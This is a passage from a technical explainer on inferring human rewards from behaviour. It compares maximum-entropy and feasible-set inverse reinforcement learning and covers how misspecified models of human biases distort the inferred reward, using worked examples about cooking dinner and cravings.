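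The method itself can still exclude these rewards. Suppose A is the best of three options, one person splits their days evenly between A and B, and another splits theirs between A and C. Each person's loss is limited to 0.5. If the reward is 1 for B and 0 for A and C, the first person loses 0.5, which is within the limit, but the second loses 1, which exceeds it. Using both records lowers the largest possible loss of d* from 1 to 0.667, although neither person is close to optimal.

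### When the majority is wrong

Kim and colleagues prove that maximum entropy can fail badly even when the first theorem guarantees that the feasible set is nearly right. Their counterexample has two options, A and B, and A is better. One good demonstrator almost always picks A, and m bad demonstrators always pick B. The good demonstrator has a small limit, while the bad ones have a limit of 1, which excludes nothing. The maximum-entropy estimator assigns each demonstrator a fixed β based on their limit and finds the single reward that makes all the choices most probable.

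Let the good demonstrator pick A on 95% of days, and set β = 1 for everyone. The log-likelihood, averaged over days and summed over people, is then

0.95 ln σ(Δ) + (0.05 + m) ln σ(−Δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Without the limits on Δ, this is highest when the predicted share of A equals the pooled share, 0.95/(1 + m).

| Bad demonstrators | Pooled share of A | Maximum-entropy Δ | Feasible Δ |
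| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 95.0% | 1 | −0.053 to 1 |
| 1 | 47.5% | −0.100 | −0.053 to 1 |
| 2 | 31.7% | −0.769 | −0.053 to 1 |
| 3 | 23.8% | −1 | −0.053 to 1 |

With three bad demonstrators, the estimator puts all the reward on B. The feasible set doesn't change, because a demonstrator who may lose all the reward provides no evidence about what is good.

A lower β for the bad demonstrators only raises the number of them needed to cause the failure. At β = 0.01, about 115 of them push Δ down to −0.5. They would have no influence at β = 0, but the proof assumes that every β is positive. Estimating each β from these records wouldn't help, because treating a single demonstrator who chooses B as the expert and the good demonstrator as random fits the two records better than the reverse. The feasible-set method succeeds because the observer has specified which demonstrators to trust.

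Rankings are an older way to provide such information. T-REX (2019) learns a reward from demonstrations ranked roughly by quality, using the same exponential formula to predict which of two trajectories ranks higher. The learned reward can produce better behaviour than any of the demonstrations. D-REX (2020) creates its own rankings by adding noise to a copied policy, assuming that more noise makes the policy worse. Kim and colleagues construct an example in which every ranking is correct but all the fitted reward goes to the second-best option. The example omits any comparison between the best demonstrator and the mediocre ones, which would have identified the best option.

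### Portals and arithmetic tools

Kim and colleagues tested their method on a 20-by-20 grid with a goal in one corner and 20 portals that carry the traveller from one square to another. Each demonstrator knew some of the portals and otherwise took the best route that ignored them. The observer saw 100 trajectories of 40 steps from each demonstrator. The table gives the average loss of the truly optimal policy under the inferred reward, over 20 random maps.

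| What each demonstrator knows | Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One more portal than the last | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One more portal than the last | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| One different portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |
| One different portal each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |

When each demonstrator knew a single portal, maximum entropy barely improved with additional people, while the feasible-set method combined what they knew. Kim and colleagues say that the coverage theorem predicts this result. But the theorem can't guarantee a loss below about 0.6 on this grid, because a reward for standing still on a square near the centre, which the optimal policy never does, would give that policy a loss that large. The feasible-set method's loss was far lower. The measure also has a weakness, since a reward that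 treated every action alike would get a perfect score of 0.

The second test used a language model with 1.5 billion parameters and arithmetic problems that require one to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five demonstrators used one tool correctly and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. After training, Kim and colleagues checked how often the model scored a fully correct answer above one with a single wrong tool. This win rate averaged 0.323 for maximum entropy, worse than the 0.5 they give for a constant reward, and 0.702 for the feasible-set method. With more demonstrators, the feasible-set method's rate rose from 0.637 to 0.752.

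Part of this advantage probably came from the baseline. The feasible-set method compared the demonstrations with answers in which every tool was "unknown", which provided direct evidence that "unknown" was bad. Maximum entropy used only the demonstrations, where "unknown" was common.

The maximum-entropy model also had β fixed at 1 in both experiments. Since rewards sum to 1, the model can't predict A on more than 73% of days in the one-choice example, so it couldn't fit the twenty-day record. The restriction is less severe in the gridworld, where rewards add up over many steps, but fitting β would have made the comparison fairer.

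The feasible-set method needs valid limits on lost return. When the true limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous ones, then tightening them while watching performance on held-out data. This is risky because a reward that treats every action alike fits any limits, so limits that are too tight never produce a contradiction. If the person in the twenty-day example really has Δ = 1, they lose 0.2. An observer who sets the limit at 0.05 excludes every Δ above 0.25, including the true one, and gets no warning. For the reluctant smoker, if all the reward is for abstaining, any limit below 0.8 excludes the true reward.

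## Systematic bias

Suppose A is cooking dinner at home, B is ordering a takeaway, and the person would rather cook. On evenings without a craving, they cook 80% of the time, like the person in the twenty-day record, so the true weight on cooking is 1.386. But on five evenings out of eight, they have a craving and order food without weighing the options. They therefore cook on 3/8 × 80% = 30% of days.

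Exact matching gives θ = ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.847, so the observer concludes that the person prefers takeaways. More data makes the observer surer of this. After 20 days with six home-cooked dinners, with a flat prior, there is still a 3% probability that the person prefers cooking. After 2,000 days with the same share of home-cooked dinners, the standard deviation is 1/√(2,000 × 0.21) = 0.049, which puts the estimate 17 standard deviations from zero and 46 standard deviations from the true weight.

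A tolerance of 0.2 or more brings θ to 0, but no tolerance makes it positive, because the demonstrations never score lower than the reference behaviour under the inferred reward. A tolerance based on the length of the record shrinks as the record grows, so it protects less against the bias. With the Hoeffding tolerances from the earlier table, the inferred θ is 0 after 20 days, −0.42 after 200 and −0.71 after 2,000.

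### What the estimate converges to

A general theorem describes where such an estimate ends up. Let g be the distribution that actually produces the trajectories. As the record grows, the average log-likelihood of θ approaches

E_g[ln p_θ(τ)] = E_g[ln g(τ)] − D(g‖p_θ).

Only the last term depends on θ, so the maximum-likelihood estimate converges to the θ whose predictions are nearest to g in relative entropy. The Stanford lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) give this argument and refer to Halbert White's "Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models" (*Econometrica*, 1982) for the exact conditions.

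The theorem concerns predictions. For the person with cravings, the smallest relative entropy is zero, because a weight of −0.847 predicts cooking on exactly 30% of days. A statistical test on the frequency of cooking therefore could not reveal that the Boltzmann formula explains that frequency incorrectly.

When the fit is imperfect, the limit also depends on which situations the record contains. Suppose the person sometimes chooses dinner the day before, when no craving interferes, and in those cases picks cooking 80% of the time. The observer doesn't record when each decision was made and fits a single weight.

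| Share of dinners chosen the day before | Share cooked | Limit of θ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 30% | −0.847 |
| 20% | 40% | −0.405 |
| 40% | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.405 |
| 100% | 80% | 1.386 |

The person's values are the same in every row.

*Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves that a Bayesian observer's posterior also concentrates near the hypotheses closest to the truth in relative entropy, among those the prior allows. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (2026) proves, for both correct and misspecified models, that the posterior is approximately normal in large samples. The result requires a concave log-likelihood and a log-concave prior, but no technical smoothness conditions. It suits this method well because the maximum-entropy log-likelihood is concave, and normal and Laplace priors are log-concave.

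The width of the posterior can also be wrong, as the review *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (2022) explains. Suppose the cravings come in spells, so that the person cooks every day in 30% of five-day working weeks and never in the rest. The observer's model treats days as independent. After 400 weeks its posterior has a standard deviation of 0.049, but estimates from different 400-week records would vary with a standard deviation of 0.109. The Stanford notes give a correction, the sandwich estimator, which divides the variance of the log-likelihood's slope, measured from the data, by the square of the log-likelihood's curvature. Here it would give a standard deviation of 0.109, making the interval more than twice as wide but leaving it centred on −0.847.

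### Many pairs of values and planning

The observer could blame cravings instead of tastes, but the record of choices doesn't say which is right. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study this problem in general. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which is a rule that turns any reward into behaviour and contains all of the person's skill and biases. The observer sees only the result, p(R), and wants to recover R. Several pairs produce the same dinners:

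| How the person chooses | Weight on cooking | Share cooked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 | −0.847 | 30% |
| The same, but with cravings on five evenings in eight | 1.386 | 30% |
| Boltzmann-rational with β = −1, favouring what they like less | 0.847 | 30% |
| Cooks on 30% of days whatever they want | Any number | 30% |

The last row proves that behaviour alone does not constrain the reward, because for any reward and any behaviour, there is a planner that ignores the reward and produces the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Hume's point that an "ought" cannot be derived from an "is".

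An assistant that knows nothing about the planner can't rule out a large loss by acting cautiously. Suppose cooking could be worth anything from −1 to 1 relative to a takeaway, and the assistant arranges cooking with probability a. It can lose up to 1 − a if the person wants to cook, or up to a if the person doesn't, so its worst-case loss is at least 0.5, half the largest loss any assistant could suffer. Armstrong and Mindermann take the general form of this result from work on corrupted rewards by Everitt and colleagues.

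This ambiguity is worse than the one Cao and colleagues resolved by observing behaviour in a second setting. If the observer reverses the sign of the reward and also assumes a planner that pursues the opposite of its given reward, the predicted behaviour stays the same in every setting. The misperceiving user described by Biechy and colleagues is a less extreme example that involves an ordinary bias rather than a contrived planner.

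### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Scientists often deal with rival explanations of the same data by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them, known as Kolmogorov complexity. They then construct three degenerate pairs that fit any behaviour:

- A reward of zero, with a planner that produces the observed behaviour regardless of reward.
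- A reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, with a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The negative of that reward, with a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

All three degenerate pairs are almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits the person. Let L be the length of the shortest program for a pair that fits. Running that pair's planner on its reward produces the behaviour, and a few more lines of code, of length c, turn the behaviour into any of the degenerate pairs. Each degenerate pair therefore has a program no longer than L + c. Under a prior that halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit, the degenerate pairs are less probable than the simplest pair by at most a factor of 2^c, which is about 1,000 if c is ten bits. Further observations can't increase this factor, because the pairs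 predict identical behaviour.

The same reasoning applies to the correct pair and its reversal, which adds only two minus signs. If the true account is that the person likes cooking and has cravings, the account that they dislike cooking and plan backwards is nearly as short.

The constant c depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the correct pair has a one-character program. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude this by assuming a reasonable language, in which the basic steps of their construction are short.

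They also conjecture that a sensible account of a person is much longer than the degenerate ones, because it would have to specify every bias in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers such as the last digits of a social security number affect how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. In a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky, participants differed on which choice was rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

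This conjecture is the weaker part of the case. A sensible account contains information that the behaviour doesn't, but so does every other account of how the behaviour arose, and this extra information doesn't make its program longer than the shortest one. If brains keep something like goals separate from something like planning, the sensible account might be the shortest way to generate what people do. Physicists make a similar choice when they divide the explanation of events between laws and starting conditions, and a preference for simplicity seems to serve them well. However, the argument about reversed pairs doesn't need the conjecture, because even if the correct account were the shortest, its reversal would be only a few bits longer.

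### Modest assumptions about people

Armstrong and Mindermann think the inference may still be possible. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree. They must therefore share assumptions that they didn't learn from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and hope that a small number of them, with enough data, would determine the rest.

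Some such assumptions are hard to dispute. In a comment on his post *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016), Armstrong imagines someone at gunpoint who says they are maximally happy. An observer who treats people as perfectly rational must conclude that they enjoy being threatened. Almost anyone else would say the person is lying to stay alive.

A plausible assumption can still be wrong in a particular case. Suppose the observer assumes that people get what they want more often than they would by chance. This rules out someone who always plans backwards, but not someone who does so only about dinner. If the observer applies the assumption to dinner, it will reach the wrong answer, because the person with cravings gets the preferred dinner on only 30% of days.

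The dinners chosen a day ahead are a better basis for estimating the weight. If the observer assumes that people choose according to their values when nothing is tempting them, the 80% share among those dinners gives a weight of 1.386. Another observer with the same data might assume that people make virtuous plans to impress themselves and show their real tastes at dinner time, which gives −0.847. The first assumption seems more reasonable for a person who regrets most takeaways, but using regret as additional evidence requires an assumption about what it means.

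### Harmless errors in the behaviour model

An observer's model of how people choose will be partly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors in the model still leave the inferred reward usable, given unlimited data. The weaker of their two standards requires the inferred reward to have the same optimal policies as the true reward. The stronger standard requires it to rank all policies in the same order, so that it also identifies the best remaining policy when the optimal ones aren't available.

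When an observer assumes Boltzmann-rational choice based on the optimal action values that Ramachandran and Amir used, the weaker standard requires that the actions the demonstrator takes most often in every state be exactly the optimal ones. Every action must also have nonzero probability, though Skalse and Abate think most sensible algorithms could do without this. The demonstrator's other probabilities can follow any pattern. The person with cravings would meet the condition if cravings struck on fewer than three evenings in eight, because cooking would then be the more frequent choice, but would fail it if they struck on five in eight.

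The Boltzmann and maximum-causal-entropy models both meet the stronger standard, preserving the full ranking of policies, when the observer has the wrong temperature, but not under any other misspecification. A wrong β only rescales the weights, which leaves the ranking unchanged but matters when an assistant has to weigh a preference against a known inconvenience.

Maximum causal entropy has no equally simple condition for the weaker standard, as the three routes from earlier show. Two of them start on the same road. Suppose each of those two is worth 0.5 more than the separate route, and the driver is Boltzmann-rational at each junction. The driver takes the shared road on 62% of trips, which gives 31% for each route on it and 38% for the separate one. An observer who assumes maximum causal entropy compares whole routes and concludes that the separate route is best by 0.19, even though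 the driver makes the best choice most often at every junction. A Boltzmann observer would rank the routes correctly.

A model of perfect choice does worst. Skalse and Abate prove that it tolerates no misspecification under either standard.

### Small errors that reverse a reward

These standards treat a nearly correct reward the same as a badly wrong one. In the earlier paper, Skalse and Abate wrote that slightly wrong beliefs about the discount factor or the environment would "presumably" lead to similar optimal policies. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that this isn't guaranteed.

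They measure the distance between two rewards by first removing every difference that can't affect the ranking of policies, such as a constant added to all rewards. They then scale both rewards to length 1 and take half the distance between them. The result is 0 if the rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 if one is the reverse of the other. With just two options, the result is always 0 or 1 if the person has a preference. For example, weights of 1.386 and 0.1 are at distance 0, while 1.386 and −0.847 are at distance 1.

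Under this measure, no continuous model of behaviour guarantees that a small change in the observed policy leads to a small error in the reward. In the twenty-day choice, for example, a weight of 0.01 predicts A on 50.25% of days and a weight of −0.01 predicts it on 49.75%, so a change of half a percentage point reverses the reward. Requiring all rewards to have the same overall size doesn't help, because a reward of 5.01 for A and 5 for B is large and still expresses almost no preference.

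This result matters less when the person is nearly indifferent. If the true weight is 0.01 and the temperature is known, acting on the reversed reward loses only 0.01 per choice. The measure doesn't reflect this because it discards scale. But if the person is much more erratic than the observer believes, a nearly even split can result from a strong preference, and the loss is then large.

Skalse and Abate also prove that any error in the discount factor, however small, can produce a distance of at least 0.5 in any environment where actions make a difference. They call rewards at that distance nearly orthogonal, although the angle between them is 60 degrees. In the earlier example of exercise and rest, suppose the true discount factor is 0.9, exercise is worth 1 more than rest, and yesterday's choice makes no difference. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.89 might infer that exercise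 is worth 179 and that a day following exercise is worth −200. This fits the behaviour perfectly, because 179 − 0.89 × 200 = 1. At the true discount factor, the total is 179 − 0.9 × 200 = −1, so the inferred reward makes rest the better choice.

The reversal occurs only when two huge quantities almost cancel. Under the ordinary explanation given earlier, in which a day after exercise is worth 2, the same error in the discount factor changes the total by only 0.02. A prior that favours moderate rewards would make the extreme explanation very improbable. Skalse and Abate agree that limiting the set of possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results, provided the set still contains the true reward.

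A similar theorem covers false beliefs about the environment. Suppose a person has an even chance of winning a bet that is worth 1 to them, but the observer thinks the chance is 51%. The observer could infer a reward of 99 for winning and −101 for losing, since 0.51 × 99 − 0.49 × 101 = 1. At the true odds, that reward makes the bet worth −1. The theorem applies to all three standard models, and again it shows only that the observer has no guarantee against such errors. How often they occur depends on which rewards the observer considers and how the learning algorithm chooses among them.

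### When model error limits reward error

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives a similar worst case, but also a reason for optimism. The worst case involves continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel. Given any finite record, the paper constructs a demonstrator whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the assumed model in relative entropy and makes each recorded action the most probable one, but whose true reward weights are far from the inferred ones. This demonstrator is especially likely to choose actions within tiny ranges around the recorded ones. In the paper's illustration, the observer sees one action and infers a parameter near 1, while the true value is near 0.

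This demonstrator's bias depends on which actions the observer recorded. Real biases cannot depend on this, and Hong and colleagues consider the construction unlikely to arise in practice.

Their positive result needs the log-likelihood to curve downwards by at least some amount c as the weights change. For a long record, a short argument gives the bound. Let θ* be the true weights and θ̃ the weights that the observer infers, which are those nearest to the actual behaviour g in relative entropy. Because the loss curves by at least c between the two,

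(c/2) ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ D(g‖p_θ*) − D(g‖p_θ̃) ≤ D(g‖p_θ*).

The squared error in the weights is therefore at most 2/c times the model error, where the model error is the relative entropy between what the person does and what the model predicts from the true weights. (The printed proof takes a longer route and mistakes one average for a relative entropy. It also assumes that the demonstrator's own behaviour has the required curvature, which the argument here doesn't need.)

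The table applies this to the person who likes cooking. The lowest curvature between the true and inferred weights is 0.16 in every row.

| Evenings with cravings | Share cooked | Inferred θ | Model error | Error in θ | Bound on error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 72% | 0.944 | 0.018 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| 25% | 60% | 0.405 | 0.105 | 0.98 | 1.14 |
| 37.5% | 50% | 0 | 0.223 | 1.39 | 1.67 |
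| 62.5% | 30% | −0.847 | 0.583 | 2.23 | 2.70 |

The error in θ grows steadily as cravings become more frequent, as Hong and colleagues expect. Once cravings occur on more than three evenings in eight, θ changes sign and the distance that Skalse and Abate use jumps from 0 to 1. Both papers are right about this example. A slightly better model of the person always brings θ closer to 1.386, but an observer who needs to know which dinner the person prefers benefits only once the model is good enough to make θ positive.

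The bound is also less strict than it may appear. It applies to the squared distance, so reducing the model error to a hundredth of its size reduces the bound on the distance only to a tenth. If some features are redundant, c is zero and the bound is infinite. Hong and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the data determine the reward uniquely, but Skalse and Abate criticise this assumption because most real problems violate it.

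The likelihood can also lack curvature when no features are redundant. In a three-by-three grid described by Hong and colleagues, moving up is best when the reward parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. Seeing the agent move up is therefore consistent with two separate ranges, and a small error in the model could shift the estimate from one to the other. The maximum-entropy likelihood with a linear reward avoids this problem because it is always concave.

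### Tests with simulated and human biases

Hong and colleagues also bound the model error for particular biases. For a demonstrator who discounts the future too steeply, it is at most

2 |A| R_max |γ̃ − γ*| / [(1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)],

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max the largest reward, γ̃ the discount factor that the observer assumes and γ* the one that the demonstrator uses. With five actions, a largest reward of 3 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, this comes to 500. A model that simply gave all five actions equal probability could never have an error above ln 5, or 1.61. The formula shows that the error vanishes as the two discount factors converge, but it is too loose to say how large the error will be.

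The first set of experiments used three grids of 8 by 4 squares, with a distant goal worth 3, a nearer stopping point worth 1 and lava worth 0. The agent moved in an unintended direction 30% of the time. The observer had to infer the value of the goal from 64 candidates between 1 and 4. Some demonstrators underestimated how often they would slip and took the dangerous route to the goal too readily. Others were short-sighted and settled for the nearer reward. In all three grids, the error in the inferred reward rose less than proportionally with the model error, and small model errors never produced large reward errors.

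The second set used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown parameter was the pad's horizontal position, which had 32 candidate values, and each estimate used 10,000 observations. The simulated demonstrators either misjudged the power of the engines or hadn't finished learning to fly. The results followed the same pattern.

Hong and colleagues collected flights from ten people and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, especially when the pad was off-centre. The observer's model of the player mixed a near-optimal policy with the imitation policy. As the imitation policy's share rose, the error in the inferred position fell, with no sign of sudden failure.

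This is useful evidence because the mistakes came from people and the experimenters knew the true goal. But the test was easy, because each step moved the model directly towards the policy that generated the data, so it was almost certain to end close to the right answer. In practice, researchers who improve a model of human behaviour may correct one bias and leave another that the first had been cancelling out. The reward also had a single parameter, and every candidate was a plausible goal, so the observer never had to consider that a player might want to crash.

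### When a bias reveals more

An observer who models a bias correctly can sometimes learn more from a biased person than from someone who chooses optimally. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulate short-sightedness, optimism, an illusion of control and several other biases by altering the equation for optimal planning one part at a time. They compute the posterior over rewards and score it by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true reward.

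In one test, a simulated driver merges between two cars, and the observer must decide which of four rewards the driver has. Before seeing anything, the observer has a log loss of ln 4 = 1.386. The fewer steps the driver plans ahead, the more short-sighted it is.

| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Information gained | Similarity of a point estimate to the true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.696 | 0.999 |
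| 5 | 0.824 | 0.562 | 0.940 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.004 | 0.350 |

The most far-sighted driver merges in much the same way under all four rewards, so watching it reveals almost nothing about which reward it has. The more short-sighted drivers leave the road to overtake if they care enough about speed, and merge otherwise. Watching them therefore gives about one bit of information about the reward (ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats).

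The pattern also held in 20 small random environments with 64 possible rewards. With enough data, every bias except one, a model of how people weigh gains and losses, had some setting that revealed more than perfect choice did. Chan and colleagues also prove that even Boltzmann-rational noise can be far more informative than perfect choice. In the twenty-day example, a perfect chooser with a positive weight picks A every day, which reveals only that the weight is positive, while a noisy chooser picks A more often when the weight is larger.

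The advantage depends on the kind of bias. Choices driven by cravings unrelated to a person's values give no information about those values. If the observer knows that such cravings occur on five evenings in eight, it can infer the correct weight of 1.386 from a 30% share of home-cooked dinners. But the standard deviation after 2,000 days is 0.171, compared with 0.056 for someone without cravings, so the observer would need about nine times as many days to reach the same precision.

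Wrongly assuming Boltzmann-rational choice can be worse than ignoring the data. Chan and colleagues found this in both the random environments and the driving test, and it also happens quickly in the dinner example. Suppose an observer who ignores cravings starts by giving weights of 1.386 and −1.386 equal probability, for a log loss of 0.693. After ten days with three home-cooked dinners, the observer gives the true weight a probability of 1 in 257, and the log loss rises to 5.55.

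An approximate model of the bias was often enough to improve on the Boltzmann assumption. Inference usually improved when the observer knew the type of bias but not its strength, and it also improved when the observer modelled the wrong kind of short-sightedness. The dinners give a similar result.

| Assumed share of evenings with cravings | Inferred weight on cooking |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | −0.847 |
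| 20% | −0.511 |
| 40% | 0 |
| 50% | 0.405 |
| 62.5% (correct) | 1.386 |
| 69% | 3.401 |

Any assumed share between 40% and 70% gives the inferred preference the correct sign, but its strength varies greatly within that range. Above 70%, no weight can reproduce how often the person cooks.

Evidence from real people remains scarce. Chan and colleagues say they used simulations because scoring an inferred reward requires knowing the true one, and an experimenter who asks people for it must make assumptions about the biases in their answers. Lunar Lander experiments avoid this problem by giving players a goal, but experimenters can't assign preferences such as a person's tastes in food.

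Asking people to compare outcomes doesn't avoid the problem either. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which infers a reward from such comparisons, usually assumes that people answer rationally and in line with their long-term objectives. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) contrasts this assumption with survey research showing that incomplete or inaccurate information sways people's answers and that a few unrepresentative examples can bias their preferences. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) infers the bias itself from behaviour. For the person with cravings, that would mean estimating how often they strike, which is impossible from the record of dinners without a further assumption about what the person wants.

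## Allowing for a wrong model of the demonstrator

An observer who suspects that the Boltzmann formula doesn't describe someone's behaviour correctly can trust the record less, add the suspected bias to the model, learn the bias from other behaviour, or look for evidence besides demonstrations. The person who likes cooking but has cravings is a good test case for these remedies, because the true weight on cooking is 1.386 but exact matching gives −0.847.

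### Conditioning on nearly the same data

Bayes' rule normally conditions on the event that the model generated exactly the recorded data, which never happened if the model is wrong. In *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, Miller and Dunson (2015) condition on the weaker event that the model generated data close to the recorded data. They call the result a coarsened posterior.

The observer imagines an ideal record of n days that the model generated, and treats the observed record as a slightly corrupted copy. Let D be the relative entropy of the observed frequencies with respect to the ideal ones. The observer believes that D is below some limit R, but doesn't know R and gives it an exponential prior with mean 1/α. The probability that R exceeds D is then exp(−αD).

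The observer never sees the ideal record, so the calculation averages this factor over all the ideal records that a given θ could generate. Their frequencies vary around the model's prediction with a variance proportional to 1/n, and the factor exp(−αD) adds a further spread proportional to 1/α. The total, 1/n + 1/α, is what a record of αn/(α + n) days would have. The coarsened posterior is therefore approximately

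p(θ | record) ∝ p(θ) × (likelihood of the record)^(α/(α + n)).

A short record keeps almost its full weight, but a long one never counts for more than α days.

Miller and Dunson choose α based on how far the corruption might move a frequency. For a frequency near one half and a shift of about ε, they set α = 1/(2ε²). In their example, experimenters test whether a success rate is exactly 50% and allow for a shift of 0.02, so α is 1,250. If flawed experiments succeed 51% of the time, the ordinary posterior eventually rejects 50% with near certainty, while the coarsened posterior continues to favour it. If they succeed 56% of the time, both posteriors eventually reject 50%.

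For the dinners, α = 50 allows for a shift of about 0.1. Raising the maximum-entropy likelihood to a power reduces the effective number of trajectories but does not change the feature averages f̂. The table shows the result for 2,000 days with 30% of dinners cooked at home.

| Allowance | Effective days | Peak of θ, flat prior | Standard deviation, flat prior | Peak of θ, prior favouring cooking |
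| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2,000 | −0.847 | 0.049 | −0.825 |
| α = 50 | 49 | −0.847 | 0.312 | −0.233 |
| α = 10 | 10 | −0.847 | 0.692 | 0.626 |

With a flat prior, coarsening makes the observer less confident but does not change the estimate. At α = 50, the observer still assigns a probability of only about 0.3% to the person preferring to cook.

The last column uses a normal prior with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.5, which an observer might choose for someone who owns a shelf of cookbooks. Coarsening stops a long record from overwhelming such a prior, which is an advantage over the ordinary posterior, but the correct sign at α = 10 comes from the prior.

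Choosing α to match the corruption doesn't help much either. The relative entropy between the observed dinners and those the person would choose without cravings is 0.583, which gives α = 1.7. Two thousand dinners then count as fewer than two, and with a flat prior the observer still assigns a 75% probability to the person preferring takeaways. Miller and Dunson acknowledge the opposite problem, that the posterior is needlessly wide when the model is better than the observer feared.

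Other ways of weakening the likelihood have similar trouble. In one test in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020), a tempered posterior, which raises the likelihood to a fractional power, could not overcome a severe bias in estimating the smallest treatment effect that matters to patients. A Gibbs posterior replaces the log-likelihood with a loss function, and *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties* (2026) explains that it approximates a coarsened posterior in large samples. In the treatment-effect test, a Gibbs posterior reached its intended 95% coverage under one tuning method. The loss function worked because it defined the medical quantity directly. A loss function for a person's values would have to measure the distance between a guess and what the person wants, which the observer can't see.

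*Robustifying likelihoods by optimistically re-weighting data* (2023) reduces the influence of data points that fit the model badly. A weight of −0.847 predicts the 30% share exactly, so no dinner fits badly here.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* allows for a demonstrator who follows a reward close to the true one, as long as that reward is the same in every environment. If the observer's only error is in the temperature, the paper's upper bound on the return the demonstrator loses grows with the square of that error, so small errors hardly matter. Cravings break the assumption of a constant reward, because the person acts on a weight of −0.847 at dinner time and 1.386 when choosing the day before.

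### A tolerance as a theory of error

Approximate Bayesian computation produces the same kind of posterior, although it addresses a different problem. Scientists use it when they can simulate data from a model but have no usable formula for the likelihood. They draw a value of θ from the prior, simulate a record, and keep θ if the simulated record is within a tolerance of the real one. With a tolerance of 0.1 on the share of home-cooked dinners, this keeps weights between about −1.386 and −0.405. A maximum-entropy observer with the same tolerance would report only −0.405, the weakest preference in that range.

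*Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) gives exact results* (Wilkinson, 2008) proves that the values kept are exact draws from the posterior for a slightly different model, in which the record equals the original model's output at the best θ plus an independent error. A hard cut-off corresponds to an error that is equally likely to be anywhere within the tolerance. For any other error distribution, the scientist keeps θ with a probability proportional to the density of the error needed to turn the simulated record into the real one. This holds because the likelihood of θ in the new model is the average of that density over all the records that θ could generate, and the chance of keeping θ is proportional to the same average.

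The theorem lets an observer check a tolerance against what they know about the person. Setting a tolerance of 0.1 means assuming that the recorded share is wrong by at most 0.1, equally often in each direction, and by an amount unrelated to what the person likes. Cravings only lower the share, and the amount depends on the preference. They lowered it by 0.5 here, but would have lowered it by 0.25 for someone who would otherwise cook on 40% of days. An observer could recover the 80% by using an error centred on −0.5, but only if they knew the size of the bias in advance. Wilkinson adds that there was no guidance on how to describe such an error for models with random output.

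No published method appears to use a coarsened posterior to guard reward inference against a wrong model of the person. Hong and colleagues listed making reward inference robust to such errors as future work. The nearest application is *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Summary Data* (2017), which uses approximate Bayesian computation when the observer has only summaries of the demonstrator's paths. In a toy problem, this method recovered rewards about as well as an exact method and did so much faster. It also produced a reasonable posterior for a model of how people use a computer interface, based on measurements of real users. Its tolerance made up for missing detail in the data, but the method still relied on a correct model of the user.

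### Adding the bias to the model

Suppose a constant impulse b pulls the person towards a takeaway every evening, so that the log-odds of cooking are θ + b. An impulse of about −2.23 produces the same 30% share as the cravings did. The record alone determines only the sum, θ + b = −0.847, but an observer who knows b can subtract it to get the correct weight of 1.386.

The observer's beliefs about the two terms then depend on the priors, even after unlimited data. If θ and b both have normal priors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, θ has a posterior mean of −0.42 and a standard deviation of 0.71, and the probability that the person prefers cooking is 27%. If the prior for b instead has a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the posterior mean of θ is 0.92 and the probability is 98%. Rough knowledge of the impulse is therefore enough to recover the correct sign of θ, but the observer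 has to get that knowledge from a source other than the dinners.

Evans and colleagues infer more from behaviour by modelling how temptation changes with distance. In their model of hyperbolic discounting, a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value. Suppose k is 1, a doughnut is worth 6 and a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 10. When the doughnut shop is 5 steps away and the café 7, the doughnut counts for 1 and the meal for 1.25, so the person sets off for the café. When the shop is 1 step away and the café 3, they count for 3 and 2.5, and the person stops for a doughnut. Someone who foresees this may take a longer route to avoid the shop, which is evidence of temptation that the final choice alone would not provide.

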